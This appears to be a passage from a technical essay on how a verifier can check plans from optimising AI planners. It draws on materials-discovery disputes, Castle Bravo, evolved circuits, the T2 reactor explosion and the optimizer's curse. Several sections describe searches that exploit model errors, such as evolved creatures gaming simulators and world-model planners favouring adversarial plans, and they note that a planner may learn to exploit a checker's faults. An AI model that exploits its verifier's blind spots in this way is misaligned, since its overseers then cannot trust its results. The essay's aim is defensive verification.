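In 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a database of up to 2.2 million crystals that its models predicted to be stable. The same year, a group at Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials out of 58 predicted targets in 17 days. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged.

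Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. Their main objection was that the calculations gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, while in real samples two elements often share the same positions at random. Of the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, they found that 24 showed no evidence of this predicted order and had a known disordered version. They also judged that 18 of the 36 had very poor fits to the X-ray data, and that 3 were already in the standard database of known crystals.

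One of the targets was Mg₃NiO₄. Its predicted structure has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, but those peaks were missing. The spacing of the atoms also matched that expected for an ordinary random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in the right proportions, and chemists have studied such mixtures for years. Five other products were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

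In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the other 40 claimed successes by hand, they confirmed 36 and called 4 inconclusive, so the revised result is 36 out of 57. Reviewers checked this reanalysis.

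Both sides can be right about many of the samples, because the corrected count accepts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. That may be fair for judging whether a robot can make something close to a requested compound. It isn't good enough for a safety proof, because disorder can change a material's properties and the verifier would have checked the ordered crystal.

According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidate materials were at once new, credible and useful. Their criticism is of the computed list, so it doesn't depend on what the A-Lab made.

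Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tested predictions from three other large databases. They melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that the databases listed as stable or nearly so. Only three were new and formed a predicted ordered structure. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, and eleven separated into a mixture of other substances.

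Heat is one reason for the disorder. The databases compare energies at absolute zero, but high temperatures favor random arrangements because there are so many of them. If two elements share a set of positions equally, the advantage of randomness is kT × ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. In Hf₂MoIr, one of the ten, molybdenum and iridium could share half of the positions. At 1,000 degrees Celsius, the temperature at which the team heated that sample for a week, the advantage is about 38 meV per atom, and the predicted order would have to save more energy than that to survive.

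Predictions can be much more accurate for familiar materials. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project limited to one well-understood family of compounds, in which 15 of 16 predicted crystals formed as expected. In another project, on sulfides and selenides, none of 15 did. A single success rate for all materials would therefore be of little use to a verifier.

They also tried a model that estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone. Nine of the ten disordered compounds scored above 0.5, and the three new ordered ones scored 0.2 or below. So a verifier that rejected scores above 0.5 would have rejected nearly all the disordered compounds and kept all three new ordered ones. But a low score did not guarantee success. A compound of gadolinium, iron and germanium scored about 0.01 and still separated into four known substances.

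An ordinary novelty score could easily miss the disorder, because it would check the ordered crystal in the plan rather than the disordered one that comes out of the furnace. The Materials Project, the database behind the A-Lab's targets, contains no disordered crystals of this kind, so a predicted ordered crystal can look just like the training data.

### Almost everything is new in high dimensions

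Many people think of interpolation as prediction within the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data. In two dimensions, a rubber band stretched around the points would trace its outline. A checker could treat the hull as the regime and reject everything outside it, but this rule is not necessarily reliable.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. As a rough illustration, suppose each case has 100 independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance that all of them lie between 0.05 and 0.95 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so almost every case has at least one feature near the end of its range. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020)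 adds that if there are more dimensions than data points, the hull is flat, like a triangle in a room, and a new point will practically never lie on it.

Neural networks still do well on many of these new points, so a hull test in the raw features would reject nearly everything, including many correct predictions. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that activity in a trained network's last hidden layer varies along only a few dimensions, and that most test points lie within the hull in that smaller space. He also concludes that being inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion for whether a network will do well.

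The extrapolation grade is more lenient than a hull test, which is useful but allows less accurate predictions. If a model with two inputs is a flat surface fitted to three points, the region with a grade of at most 1 has four times the area of the triangle between the points. At the corners of that region, the grade is still 1, but the weights on the three points are 1, 1 and −1, so errors in the data can triple in the prediction.

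### Using the scores in a verifier

A high score means that the verifier has no measured error for the model in that case, though the prediction may still be good. Without any training aimed at high pressure, the eSEN potential had an error of 41.7 meV per atom at 150 GPa, which some plans could tolerate. The verifier still has to treat the step as unproven unless other evidence supports it.

The verifier can conclude from a low score only that the case resembles the training data in the chosen features. To get an error figure, someone has to measure the model's errors on separate cases with similarly low scores, ideally by comparing its predictions with experiments. The pressure tests and the molecule test all used quantum calculations as the reference, so they don't measure errors in those calculations. For example, a model trained on calculated band gaps will reproduce the calculations'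 well-known underestimate, even for familiar materials.

A stricter threshold usually makes the accepted predictions more reliable but leaves fewer of them. In the test by Mehdi and colleagues, the classifier was at least 70 per cent confident about 54 per cent of the molecules, and it labelled 83 per cent of these correctly. Requiring 99 per cent confidence raised the accuracy to 98 per cent but left only 11 per cent of the molecules. A very strict verifier would reject most new materials, which are often the reason for using a powerful planner. The right threshold depends on the harm a wrong prediction could do and the cost of a test.

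The written record for a fitted potential could then combine several conditions, such as pressures up to 25 GPa, elements from a stated list, an extrapolation grade of at most 2 for every atom, and a predicted probability of disorder below 0.2. It could also include the error measured on samples that met all four. The verifier would still need evidence that the factory had made the material the plan describes.

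## Looking for mechanisms the model leaves out

Written limits and proofs cover only the quantities a model tracks, so a plan can satisfy all of them and still end badly because of a process the model leaves out.

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, gives its maximum predicted yield as 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout fell on inhabited islands more than a hundred miles away. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that about 665 people in the Marshall Islands were overexposed to radiation, and one of the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat died.

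The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 and expected little from lithium-7, but lithium-7 added a great deal to the yield. The mistake was in how the calculation treated lithium-7, so rechecking the fuel's composition would not have helped. The predicted maximum yield covered only the reactions that the designers took seriously.

Accounts differ on whether Bravo's designers overlooked lithium-7 or underestimated its effect. A reader's comment under Wellerstein's essay quotes the historian Lorna Arnold, who wrote that they had ignored an important reaction in it. Wellerstein replied that "ignored" can't be correct, since they had been planning to test lithium-7 well before Bravo and must have done some preliminary calculations. A checker can guard against an oversight by using a longer list of possible reactions. If lithium-7 was already listed with a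 small estimated effect, the checker would need to ask for the evidence behind that estimate.

### Circuits that used unmodelled physics

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes an experiment he first presented in 1996. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that starts with random designs, then repeatedly recombines the best ones and adds random changes. It designed a circuit on a square of 100 logic cells in a chip that a computer can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, and many people thought such fast parts could not time waves lasting a tenth of a millisecond or more.

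The program loaded every candidate onto the actual chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the tones. After 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of cells at 0 or 1 to find which cells mattered. He could fix all but 32 without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell took its output as an input. Thompson suggests that the disconnected cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

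A logic-level simulator represents each cell only by its logical function and its connections, so holding a disconnected cell at a constant value changes nothing in the simulation. The simulator would probably not have reproduced the tone detection either, because, as Thompson points out, the circuit wasn't using its gates to do logic. A verifier could correctly prove from the wiring diagram that the disconnected cells have no effect on the output, but on the actual chip they do affect it.

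Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a similar experiment in which a genetic algorithm connected ten transistors through programmable switches. The goal was a circuit that oscillated at 25 kilohertz without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, and the signals were steady enough to pass a 2-millisecond measurement. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. A simulation of the transistors alone could not have shown this, because it would have left out the computers and their radio signals. Bird and Layzell argue that simulations are limited in this way in general, because people must decide in advance which interactions to program and leave out those they consider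 irrelevant.

In both experiments the search ran on physical hardware, so it could select for effects that nobody had modelled. A planner that searched only within the verifier's model could not, though its plans might still produce such an effect by accident. A planner with experience of real equipment, or with a better model of its own, could rely on one deliberately.

### Listing what the model treats as negligible

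The easiest defence is to list, in each working model's record, every effect that its makers left out as too small, along with the conditions that would make that effect large.

Suppose a 9 kg iron load hangs at rest from the spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. The load weighs 88 newtons, and it takes 100 newtons to stretch the spring to its tested limit of 10 cm. An extra downward force of more than about 12 newtons would therefore stretch the spring past that limit. The table compares some forces the model leaves out with that margin.

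| Omitted force | Usual size | What would make it large | Size in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetism | None | An electromagnet under the load | Can easily exceed 12 newtons |
| Movement of the support | None on a fixed hook | A lift accelerating upwards at 1 metre per second squared | 9 newtons, or up to 18 if it starts abruptly |
| Wind | Almost none indoors | A gale blowing straight down | About 3 newtons |
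| Buoyancy | 0.01 newtons upwards | Water around the load | 11 newtons upwards, which reduces the stretch |

The verifier can search each plan for the conditions in the third column. If a plan puts the spring in a lift, someone has to add the lift's acceleration to the model before the verifier can approve the plan. Wind alone can't use up the margin, even in a gale, so the record can mark it as safe to ignore for this load.

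An entry marked "negligible" needs evidence from a place where the effect would have shown up. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb on a coral reef in 1952. The test produced a lot of fallout, but Wellerstein says many planners believed it had produced very little. The wind had carried the fallout over open sea, and the only radiation monitoring seems to have been on islands.

A checker can also look for interactions by considering how each pair of substances or objects in a plan might affect each other. Twenty substances make a manageable 190 pairs, but 1,140 groups of three. Phenomena ranking tables can help experts decide which interactions deserve study. The list of interactions may still be incomplete, so the checker also needs methods that work without one.

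### Bounding the outcome with conservation laws

Conservation of energy can bound a chemical reaction as well as a falling load. The simplest bound is the adiabatic temperature rise, the amount by which a mixture heats itself if no heat escapes. Suppose a reaction releases 200 kilojoules per kilogram, and it takes 2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of the mixture by one kelvin. The rise is then

200 / 2 = 100 kelvin

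If the cooling fails at 180 degrees Celsius, before much of the reaction has happened, the mixture can reach 280 degrees. Even if half of the reaction is over by then, the rest can heat the mixture to 230 degrees. If the laboratory tests stopped at 200 degrees, the plan depends on untested chemistry in both cases. The checker doesn't need to know how fast the reaction goes to calculate these temperatures, since the speed affects only how soon the mixture gets hot.

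But 280 degrees is an upper limit only if the intended reaction is the only source of heat. Suppose a second reaction starts at 220 degrees and releases 600 kilojoules per kilogram. If the heat capacity stays the same, the second reaction adds another 300 kelvin, and the mixture can reach 580 degrees.

To cover reactions that nobody has listed, the verifier can calculate how much energy the mixture would release if its atoms rearranged into the most stable compounds they can form. No chemical reaction among those atoms can release more. This bound is often far above the energy released in practice, so a verifier that uses it will reject many safe plans. The calculation also has to include anything that could get into the vessel, such as air through a leak or water from a cooling system.

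Conservation of mass gives similar limits, because chemical reactions neither create nor destroy atoms. A mixture with no chlorine can't produce chlorine gas, whatever reactions occur. If hydrogen makes up 1 per cent of a mixture's mass, each kilogram can release at most 10 grams of hydrogen gas, or about 120 litres at room temperature and pressure. The engineer can then check whether the vessel and its vents can handle that much gas.

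### The T2 Laboratories explosion

In 2007, the T2 Laboratories chemical plant in Jacksonville, Florida, had an accident much like the one in the example. The plant made a fuel additive in a reactor of about 9,300 litres. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme. The reaction gave off heat, and operators normally started cooling the reactor at about 182 °C.

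On 19 December, during the 175th batch, a reactor at T2 Laboratories burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. Four people died and 32 were injured. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), insufficient cooling was the only credible cause.

The Board's investigators commissioned tests of the recipe in small sealed cells and found two reactions. The intended one occurred at about 177 degrees. Above 199 degrees, a far more energetic reaction began between the sodium and the solvent. It raised the temperature by as much as 1,300 degrees per minute and burst the cells.

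T2's chemist had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, but he reported that the temperature never went above 193 degrees, about six degrees below the point where the second reaction starts. The Board concluded that the owners probably didn't know about that reaction, although a 1960 patent had suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's normal operating temperature.

A written limit of 193 degrees, combined with a bound on the temperature after a loss of cooling, could have shown that a single failure might take the mixture into untested conditions, though it would not have revealed the second reaction. Checking the ingredients in pairs would also have helped. The recipe contained sodium, the organic compound, the solvent and some mineral oil that came with the sodium, so there were only six pairs. Nobody expected the solvent to react much, as with lithium-7 in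 Castle Bravo.

The small reactor also gave no indication of how much cooling the large one would need, because it occasionally needed heating but never cooling. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume has about 1/21 as much surface per litre, so each litre loses heat much more slowly. Heat that would escape unnoticed from a laboratory flask can build up in a large reactor until the reaction runs away.

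Even a safety device needs to be designed for the right mechanism. T2 had fitted the reactor with a disk that would burst and release the pressure at 400 pounds per square inch. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that once the second reaction had started, a disk with that setting probably could not have saved the reactor, however large the disk was. A disk set at 75 would probably have vented the mixture during the first reaction and prevented the second.

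### Comparing independent models

A disagreement between two models can reveal a missing mechanism, but two models can also share a mistake, as the members of an ensemble can. Two logic-level simulators from different companies would have made the same prediction about Thompson's disconnected cells, while a simulator that represented voltages and electromagnetic coupling might have made a different one.

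A comparison is more useful when the two answers come from different kinds of evidence. Suppose published energies for the intended reaction give a heat of 200 kilojoules per kilogram for a chemical mixture, but a calorimeter, which measures heat directly, records 260. A second reaction could explain the extra 60. The verifier should treat the mixture as unexplained until someone finds the source, because a reaction that adds 60 at one temperature might add far more at a higher one.

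T2 had warnings of this kind. Three of its first ten full-scale batches produced unexpected heat, one of them in an uncontrolled reaction. The company changed the recipe between batches instead of repeating the same recipe to isolate the cause. After the eleventh batch, it announced that production had started successfully.

Once engineers suspect a mechanism, they can add it to the model and see whether the discrepancy goes away. It did for some earlier circuits that Bird and Layzell describe, which stopped working when the experimenter unplugged the oscilloscope that was measuring them. A simulation that included the oscilloscope as a resistance worked, which confirmed that the oscilloscope had become part of the circuit. The same approach failed with the oscillators. A simulation with all the stray capacitance that the circuit should have contained did not oscillate, although the real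 circuit did. The programmable switches almost certainly play a part, but it has proved difficult to work out exactly how these circuits operate.

### Removing the parts that should not matter

A verifier can also require an explanation of how each step of the plan causes the next and which parts contribute. People can then test the explanation. For example, if they remove a part that supposedly has no role, the result should stay the same.

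Thompson's search for the important cells was a test of this kind, and it found cells that had no role in the wiring diagram. Such a test has to run on the real equipment or in a model that includes the missing mechanism. In a logic-level simulator, the disconnected cells would have seemed irrelevant.

A checker should remove all the supposedly irrelevant parts together, as well as one at a time, because small effects can add up. In one corner of Thompson's circuit, holding any single cell's output constant changed performance too little for the automatic test to detect, but performance was clearly worse once the program had done this to all of them.

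A checker also needs to look for omitted mechanisms in the surroundings. Bird and Layzell report that some of the oscillators worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. No reasonable circuit diagram would include the soldering iron. Before trusting such a circuit, a checker should confirm that it works in another room with the neighbouring equipment switched off.

When nothing can be removed, people can still swap parts that the model treats as identical. When Thompson loaded his best circuit onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. In the oscillators, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent. From either result, a checker can infer that the outcome depends on something the model leaves out.

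A checker can also remove a part that the account calls essential and see whether the effect remains. At T2, the reaction between sodium and the organic compound was supposed to produce the heat. When investigators tested only the sodium and the solvent, with a little mineral oil, the mixture still reached 694 degrees and burst the cell.

A verifier that applies these tests will reject a circuit that nobody can explain, even if the circuit works well. That seems reasonable for a plan that could cause serious harm, because without an explanation there is no way to tell which changes in the surroundings would make the plan fail.

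### Strange designs that rest on known physics

An unfamiliar design doesn't necessarily depend on a mechanism the model leaves out. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for new versions of LIGO, an observatory that detects ripples in spacetime by comparing laser light from two long arms. The program started with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, and adjusted hundreds of numbers to make the simulated detector more sensitive. It found 50 designs that outperformed a planned successor to LIGO in simulation, even after the team had optimised the successor's settings for the same task.

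The designs looked wrong to experts. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari says that if his students had shown him one, he would have told them, "No, no, that's ridiculous." Understanding what the program had done took months. One design sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reaches the detector. The design probably uses a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier.

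Krenn and colleagues got that far partly by removing components. They set each mirror to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept the change if it hardly affected the sensitivity. This usually eliminated most of the lasers. The remaining design was simple enough for physicists to recognise features such as cavities that filter the light and lightweight mirrors that move under its pressure.

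The team also tested their explanation for one design, a supernova detector with 10-gram mirrors. They believed that the pressure of light on these mirrors amplified the signal, so they simulated the detector again with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move. The signal was about a thousand times stronger with the 10-gram mirrors. The effect is unusual in a detector, but it generalises one that physicists had already applied to LIGO's standard layout.

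The same search also produced invalid designs. The simulation calculates the sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When the team used fewer, the program found designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies because of very narrow resonances there. The improvement disappears at the frequencies in between, so checking them exposes the problem.

To tell an unusual plan from an invalid one, a checker can first remove every part of the plan that doesn't affect the result, then ask whether separately tested physics explains all of the remaining effect. It should then add the terms the model left out and see whether the effect survives. Thompson's circuit fails if the checker models only digital logic, because some of the cells the circuit needs have no logical role. It might pass in a model that included the coupling between cells, if such a model could be built.

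The detector designs pass the first part of the test, but some initially failed the second. The search that produced them left out thermal noise, the tiny random motion of the mirrors' coatings. The team calculated it afterwards and found it unacceptably high in designs with very short cavities. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam that averages out more of the motion, and optimised the designs again. The broadband design still needs better mirror coatings to achieve its full improvement at low frequencies.

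The work appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. The evidence for the detectors comes from simulation, but a design from another of Krenn's projects has been tested in an experiment. His team's software proposed a new way to entangle particles of light that had never interacted, and he was convinced that it must be wrong. According to Quanta Magazine, a separate mathematical analysis showed that the design should work, and a team led from Nanjing University confirmed it in December 2024 by building the experiment.

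Expert surprise would have been a poor guide in both projects. The entanglement design worked despite Krenn's doubts. The strange detector layouts followed known physics, and their main problem was thermal noise, which also affects conventional detectors and would have been on a list of omitted effects.

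## Allowing for a planner whose search favours model errors

The computer search for gravitational-wave detectors produced some invalid designs because it kept whatever scored best in the simulation. Any planner that optimises against a model selects plans the same way. A plan can score well because it is good or because errors in the model raise its score, and the score doesn't show which. So a long search tends to end with a plan whose score is too high, even if the model is accurate for most plans and the planner has no harmful aim.

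### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. In the simplest case, a planner chooses among n equally good designs, such as brackets of equal strength. A model estimates each bracket's strength, with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the bracket with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most positive error.

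If F(x) is the probability that one error is at most x standard deviations, the probability that all n errors are is F(x)ⁿ. This gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

∫ x × n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ f(x) dx

where f is the bell curve itself. The table gives the result for several values of n. The last column is the chance that the model overrates the chosen bracket by more than three standard deviations.

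| Designs searched | Average overrating | Chance of more than 3σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.5σ | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | Nearly 100% |

If σ is 10 MPa, a margin of 30 MPa is very cautious for a single bracket, since it is too small only 0.13 per cent of the time. After a search over 1,000 brackets, it is too small about three times out of four. Keeping the risk at 0.13 per cent after a search over a million brackets would take a margin of about 60 MPa. Doubling the margin is enough because large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Real models often have more large errors than a normal distribution predicts, especially when they leave out a mechanism.

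*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't require the designs to be equally good. The chosen design's estimate is at least as high as the truly best design's, and its true value is no higher. The model therefore overrates the chosen design by at least as much as it overrates the best one. Since the errors for the best design average zero, the model can't underrate the chosen design on average.

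The effect is smaller when the designs differ in quality. For three designs spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overrating is 0.54σ, compared with 0.85σ for three equal ones. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22σ, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader found an error in their simulation.

Errors that designs share reduce the bias from the planner's search. If the model overestimates every bracket's strength by 5 MPa, that error doesn't affect which bracket the planner picks, though the verifier still has to allow for it. A million small variations on one bracket share most of their errors, so they behave like a much smaller number of independent designs. A planner that tries many materials and mechanisms encounters new errors with each one.

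Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value that people would have expected before the analysis. If the true strengths average μ and vary with standard deviation τ, the corrected estimate is

μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − μ)

When τ equals σ, this halves the distance from the average. With the right values of μ, τ and σ, the correction removes the average overrating, however many designs the planner searches. Ben-Haim asks where these values would come from. Engineers can use tests to estimate them only inside the validation domain.

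### What a search does to an error rate

Suppose a model is accurate for all but 1 design in 10,000 and greatly overrates that one. An engineer who tests 1,000 random designs has a 90 per cent chance of finding no overrated designs. A planner that searches 100,000 designs will come across about ten, and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding none. If the model rates the overrated designs above all the others, the planner will almost certainly choose one.

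*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the model overrates a fraction p of ordinary candidates, the chance that it overrates the best-scoring of N candidates can be as high as about N × p, capped at 1. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ has the same weakness, because an ε measured on ordinary steps doesn't apply to steps that a search selected.

The error rate can also overstate the risk, since the errors may affect only designs that the model ranks low. Ma and Zhao tested this on machine-learning settings whose true performance they already knew. They trained two models with the same recipe. An ordinary accuracy test could not have distinguished them, because each overrated about 25 per cent of ordinary candidates by more than the allowed amount. But when each model was used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, one never overrated its choice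 by that much and the other always did.

A limit on the maximum error holds even when the planner's search favours model errors. If F = kx is accurate to 1 per cent at every stretch up to 10 cm, it is accurate to 1 per cent at whichever of those stretches the planner picks. A record of validity conditions should therefore state the largest error, not the average. But people usually infer the largest error from a limited number of tests, and a search can find conditions between those tested where the error is larger.

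### Simulators and learned models

Researchers who breed virtual creatures and designs by artificial evolution have seen this for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts:

- In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a physics simulator. The simulator calculated motion in short time steps, which was too crude for fast movements. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors added up and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.
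- In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. It created a force too large for the computer to store, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero, so the landing appeared perfectly gentle.
- William Punch searched for arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy. The program put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had not ruled out.

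In each case, the search program kept only high scorers. Sims's swimmers gained energy without a source, so a separate check on conservation of energy would have caught them.

Learned world models have similar faults, and a planner that searches for longer can find them. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on several published models that predict what a camera will see after a series of actions. One task, called Wall, was to move through a door into another room. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted outcome was closest to the goal, sampled 300 more around those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The team then ran the plan from every round in a simulator that stood in for the real world.

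The plans solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the model predicted better and better results throughout. The final plans failed on more than half of the problems that plans from an earlier round had solved.

The team traced the fault to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action. Its ordinary test error looked normal, but the search chose plans with overly large actions, which worked in the model and failed in the simulator. After the team fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82 per cent.

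Only some planners were affected. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent.

The same thing happens when engineers optimise physical designs against fitted models. *HFORD* (2026) gives an example from the design of tiny inductors for high-frequency chips. The optimiser finds a design that the fitted model predicts will match the target almost perfectly, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows a large mismatch, even though the model was accurate on held-out designs. In drug design, *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* warns that a program may attach long, flexible chains to a molecule. The chains raise the predicted binding score by adding contacts with the target protein, but they make the molecule harder to produce and less able to get into cells.

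### Penalties for uncertainty

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty from a plan's score where the model is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

penalised score = predicted score − λ × u

Here u is the model's uncertainty, usually the disagreement within an ensemble, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, a plan that scores 14 with an uncertainty of 5 drops to 4, below a plan that scores 10 with an uncertainty of 1, which drops to 8.

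Two methods from 2020 established the approach for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. MOPO subtracts a penalty of this kind. MOReL, as *UNIQ* (2026) describes it, treats states where the ensemble disagrees too much as off limits and gives a very large penalty for entering them. A newer variation stops the simulated path when the disagreement grows too large. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to improve an existing controller. In one experiment without the cut-off, planning in the model made the controller worse.

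Penalties can also rule out good plans. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two options, one that yields a reward half the time and one that nobody has tried. With a large enough penalty, an agent never tries the second option, even if it always yields a reward. The paper's method uses uncertainty only to cut simulations short, and lets the agent try the unknown option and keep it if it works. It was competitive with leading cautious methods across 33 datasets. Trying unknown options may be sensible for a robot that can recover from a mistake, but a verifier should accept the loss of some good plans if one failed trial could kill someone.

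The penalty fails when the uncertainty estimate is wrong. A planner that searches for high scores and low disagreement among models will tend to find cases where all the models make the same mistake. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues raised success from 39 to 61 per cent by penalising disagreement among five models. Correcting the data instead raised it to 82 per cent. The penalty probably helped less because all five models had learned the same mislabelled positions.

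### Trust regions

A trust region is a hard limit on how far the planner may move from the data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures the distance from each proposed wing to the 20 nearest wings in the training data, and does not let the optimiser exceed a threshold fixed in advance. The method then checks the selected wings with 60 further runs outside the fitted model.

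This is easy to enforce, but it excludes most new materials and doesn't protect against faults inside the region. When Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data, success on the Wall task rose from 39 to 52 per cent. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, it fell from 64 to 61 per cent. Nearly all the actions in that task were already in range, and the failures came from unusual combinations of ordinary actions.

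The verifier also needs to measure the novelty of the right quantity. Tian and colleagues scored the novelty of the model's predicted outcome, and this score was no better than chance at telling failed plans from successful ones. The planner had selected plans whose predicted outcome looked like the goal, so the predicted outcomes looked familiar even for plans that failed. Scores based on the actions did slightly better, but not well enough to rely on.

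### A second model

A checker can test the chosen plan on a second model that the planner has never searched. Suppose each model is wrong on 1 design in 10,000. If a plan exploits an error in the first model, the chance that the second model is also wrong about it is 1 in 10,000 when their errors are unrelated, but 1 in 2 when the second model shares half of the first's errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that shared data can cause such joint failures.

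Materials scientists already check search results with a second method. *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (2026) searches for stable crystals with fast fitted potentials, then recalculates the best candidates with density functional theory, because a fitted potential can wrongly assign low energies to some structures. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) found physically unrealistic structures of this kind in every fitted potential it examined, but none when it ran the same search with a simplified quantum-mechanical method.

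The second model loses its independence if the planner can keep trying. Suppose the second model's faults are unrelated to the first's, so that it wrongly accepts about 1 in 10,000 plans that exploit the first model's fault. If the planner submits 10,000 different plans of this kind, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. The verifier therefore has to count and limit attempts, and it should reveal as little as possible about why it rejected a plan.

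Tian and colleagues' own remedy does let the planner search against a second model. They trained a small network on recorded data to infer the total action between two consecutive states. During the search, a plan loses points if its actions don't match those the network infers from the predicted states. On Wall, this raised success from 39 to 76 per cent and added only 0.2 per cent to planning time. It did not help significantly where planners rarely lost solved problems, and in one such case success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. The check also can't detect a missing mechanism that leaves no mismatch between the states and the actions.

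### Limiting the search

A planner that considers fewer designs has fewer chances to find a fault in the model. This helps only a little against ordinary random errors, since going from a million designs to 1,000 reduces the average overrating of the chosen design from 4.9σ to 3.2σ. It helps much more against rare faults. If the model is faulty for 1 design in 10,000, a search over 1,000 designs has about a 10 per cent chance of including one of them, while a search over 100,000 will almost certainly include at least one.

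On Wall, stopping the search early raised success from 39 to 56 per cent. Tian and colleagues chose the stopping point by running plans on a separate set of problems, so the method needs some real trials. Stopping early also gives up the good plans that a longer search would have found. Their backwards check did better without giving up those plans.

The verifier may not know how hard the planner has searched. If a developer trained the planner on millions of simulated attempts in the same model, the planner may have learned during training to exploit the model's faults. It could then produce a bad plan without any visible search, so a limit on search has to include that training.

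### Testing the chosen design

The most reliable remedy is to measure the chosen design. A new measurement is not affected by the model's error, so it removes the overrating caused by the search. Ma and Zhao propose a rule that lets a model suggest any candidate but counts only real measurements as evidence that a candidate is good. They prove that, under this rule, even a model built to mislead can waste tests but cannot make the conclusion less reliable.

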